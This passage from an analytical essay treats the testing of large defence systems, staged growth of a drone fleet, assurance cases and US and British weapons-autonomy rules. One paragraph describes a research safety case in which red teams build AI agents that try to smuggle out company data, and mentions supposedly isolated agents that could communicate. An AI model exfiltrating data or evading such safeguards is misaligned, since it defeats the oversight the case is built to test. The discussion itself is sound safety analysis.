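The results can also be hard to judge. In *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation*, a study for the SDI office, Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues (1989) pointed to a lack of effective "oracles", or ways to tell whether a program's output is correct. After a simulated attack by 10,000 warheads, testers would know how many had got through, but not how many an error-free program would have stopped. They described the technology for testing large, distributed, real-time software as "still in its infancy".

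In-line tests are also risky because a simulated attack can be mistaken for a real one. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on the live screens of American warning centres. Fighters took off before officers had checked the sensors and found no missiles. If the same thing happened to a shield that fires within minutes, there might be no time to check. A shield busy with a simulated attack might also miss a real one. Its owners could test a tenth of it at a time and keep the rest in operation, but the test would no longer be full scale.

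### Growing a fleet from ten to a thousand

In staged fielding, the owners of a system put a small version into service, study how it performs and enlarge it only if the results are good enough. Take a fleet of interceptor drones that protects a city from attacking drones. It begins with ten drones, grows to 100 and then to 1,000, and spends a month at each size. All the drones patrol the same airspace together for four hours a day. Each month then provides the following evidence:

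| Drones | Hours flown by all drones | Hours flown by all pairs of drones | Hours flown by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 5,400 | 120 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 594,000 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 59.9 million | 120 |

Evidence about individual drones accumulates faster in a larger fleet. If ten drones operate for a month without a breakdown, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that a drone fails less than once in 400 hours. With 1,000 drones, the same month gives 95% confidence that a drone fails less than once in 40,000 hours.

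Dangerous encounters between two drones are harder to rule out, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drones. After a month with no such encounters among ten drones, engineers know only that a given pair has one less than about once in 1,800 hours. A hundred drones make 4,950 pairs, so they could still have nearly three encounters an hour. A month with no encounters among 100 drones would leave almost as much uncertainty about 1,000.

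Smaller steps reduce this uncertainty. If the city doubled the fleet each time, a perfect month would limit the possible rate at the next size to about one encounter every ten hours, but the fleet would need seven doublings to pass 1,000 drones. The city could also enlarge the patrolled area as it added drones, so that each drone had about the same number of neighbours. Encounters should then grow only in proportion to the fleet.

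The last column stays the same whatever the fleet's size, because there is only one fleet and a month provides 120 hours of evidence about failures that affect all of it. If none occurs, the true rate could still be as high as one every 40 hours. Common-cause failures and collapses that spread, as AT&T's did, belong in this column. Adding drones may make these failures more likely, but engineers can measure how often they happen only by observing the fleet for longer.

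The middle step is still very useful. Ten drones can reveal faults in a single drone and in the way two drones avoid each other. A hundred can show early crowding and radio congestion, and whether the predictions from the first month were right. If engineers measure message delay with 100 drones to within 5 per cent, the possible error from pairwise effects with 1,000 drones falls from 500 per cent to 50. The last step can reveal problems that appear only with 1,000 drones, but by then the city depends on all of them.

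Before they begin, the owners should therefore agree on a rule for stopping, because once they have bought 1,000 drones they will be reluctant to leave 900 on the ground. Before each step, the engineers could write down the range they expect for near misses, lost messages and delays. The fleet would stop growing if any result fell outside its range, even if it was better than expected, because that would show that the model behind the predictions was wrong.

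Limits on what each part may do can reduce the harm from failures that nobody predicted. The Eastport Study Group pointed out that commanders could arm only some of the battle groups, to suit the size of an attack. The city might likewise allow only 20 of its drones to fire at a time. An error in their shared software could then affect the fire of only 20 drones at once. A limit of one shot per drone would achieve much less, because 1,000 drones could still fire 1,000 shots. But in a heavy attack commanders would probably have to lift the limit, and the fleet would then be fighting in a way it never had before.

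Monitoring has to continue after the fleet reaches full size, partly because its software will change. An update sent to every drone at once puts the new program on 1,000 drones in a single step. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company then began to release such updates in stages. Staged release is sensible, but it would not catch every fault, since AT&T's faulty program ran on the national network for a month before it failed.

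Peaceful patrols don't show how well the drones intercept attackers, so premise 5 remains in doubt unless attacks are frequent. Staged fielding is even less helpful for weapons in orbit. The Eastport panel warned that a partial deployment would leave the boost phase uncovered, so the first satellites would not be a small working version of that layer.

Sensors could go up first, however, and watch other countries' test launches, the nearest thing to enemy missiles they can observe in peacetime. Bell Laboratories wished that American observation of Soviet missile tests had met the needs of Safeguard's developers much better.

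### Putting the argument in writing

Simulations, in-line tests and staged fielding produce different kinds of evidence, and somebody has to show how that evidence supports a decision to rely on the system. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, argues that developers should write one from the start of a project, because doing so will lead them to choose designs whose important properties are easier to establish.

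Jackson sets three requirements for the case. It must be auditable, so that an outsider can check it with much less effort than it took to write. It must be complete, stating every unproved assumption so that it is clear who has to justify it. It must also be sound. Jackson's examples of unsound cases include one that assumes, without good reason, that certain components fail independently.

For the drone fleet, part of the case might look like this:

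| Claim about 1,000 drones | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone recognises friendly aircraft | Component tests | Aircraft over the city resemble those in the tests |
| The drones seldom all make the same mistake | Tests of many drones on the same difficult targets | The tests include the targets that would fool them all |
| Crowding does not stop them working | Results with ten and 100 drones | No effect grows faster than the engineers allowed for |
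| Battle management can handle a heavy attack | In-line tests | Real sensors provide data as good as the simulated data |

The table does not make any of the assumptions true, but it shows an inspector where to look.

Jackson also advises developers to make claims about the real world, not the software. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, because the designers took turning wheels as proof that the aircraft was on the ground. On the wet runway, the wheels slid without turning. In the same way, "the drones never fire at friendly aircraft" is a better claim than "the drones never fire at an aircraft that transmits the right code". The American helicopters shot down over Iraq in 1994 were friendly but transmitting the wrong code. Jackson cites an analysis which found that coding errors caused only 3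 per cent of the fatal accidents attributed to software.

An unstated assumption about size can undermine even a mathematical proof. Jackson describes a standard method for searching a sorted list, which repeatedly looks at the middle item to decide which half to search next. Computer scientists had proved it correct many years earlier. But a version written in the programming language Java found the middle by adding two positions in the list, and in a list of more than about a billion items, their sum could be too large for the computer to store. The proof assumed this would never happen, which was reasonable when computers had too little memory for such a list.

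The easiest way to support a claim is often to make the claim depend on as little of the system as possible. For example, a small, separate program on each drone could control permission to fire, and engineers could examine it far more thoroughly than the rest of the software. This works well for a rule such as "never fire outside the city", which the fleet obeys if every drone does. It does not work for a claim that the fleet will stop 95 per cent of attackers, because that depends on everything the drones do together.

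AI researchers have begun to outline such cases. In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for the claim that an AI agent working inside a company would not smuggle out confidential data. The evidence would come from trials in which a "red team" built models to attempt this. The case depends on three further claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the company's safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the trials, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the trials to real use. The second claim resembles premise 5, and a change of scale would matter for the third. A case for a large group of agents would also have to state whether they can communicate. That would give someone a reason to check, which matters given the example of OpenAI's 1,200 supposedly isolated agents.

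A written case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible for the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. An assurance case therefore needs a reader willing to reject it.

### What the rules require

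The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which covers their design, testing and use. The department first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

That version requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Developers have to test it again after changes to its software, including changes that result from machine learning.

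Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The Department of Defense described this as "something more" than the tests and reviews that every weapon needs. Some weapons are exempt from the extra review, though they must still pass their tests. These include weapons that defend bases, under an operator's supervision, against saturation attacks, which use so many missiles or drones that they may overwhelm the defence. The exemption therefore covers some of the cases in which numbers matter most.

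The directive therefore addresses premise 5 but contains little about premise 4. It does not specify how many weapons a test must include. Realistic conditions for one drone in a swarm of 1,000 would include the other 999, but an official could also take the phrase to mean realistic weather and jamming. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also lacks specific protocols for testing AI.

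On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. Any resulting update takes precedence over the 2023 wording.

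The definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need updating because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring much of battle management under the directive. Congress may also add rules, since a Senate panel has approved some for AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

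In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office, which has since lost about half its staff, issued more detailed guidance in manuals on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and on checking the models and simulations that testers rely on. The guidance on simulations is more relevant to size, because testers may be able to fly a very large swarm at full strength only in a simulation. But if the live data for checking the simulation come from ten drones, even a careful comparison does not reduce the possible errors in simulating 1,000 drones.

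The Pentagon wants larger fleets soon. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones in that report cover guidance to the armed forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

Britain relies more on assurance cases. By 2009, Jackson notes, its Ministry of Defence was asking contractors to justify their software with "reliability cases" instead of prescribing how they should write it. The ministry's safety standard requires a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Flying a thousand drones over a city is a different application from flying ten, so an inspector could use this wording to demand evidence that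 the system is safe at the larger size. But the standard does not set a minimum size for a test, so the inspector has to think to ask for that evidence.
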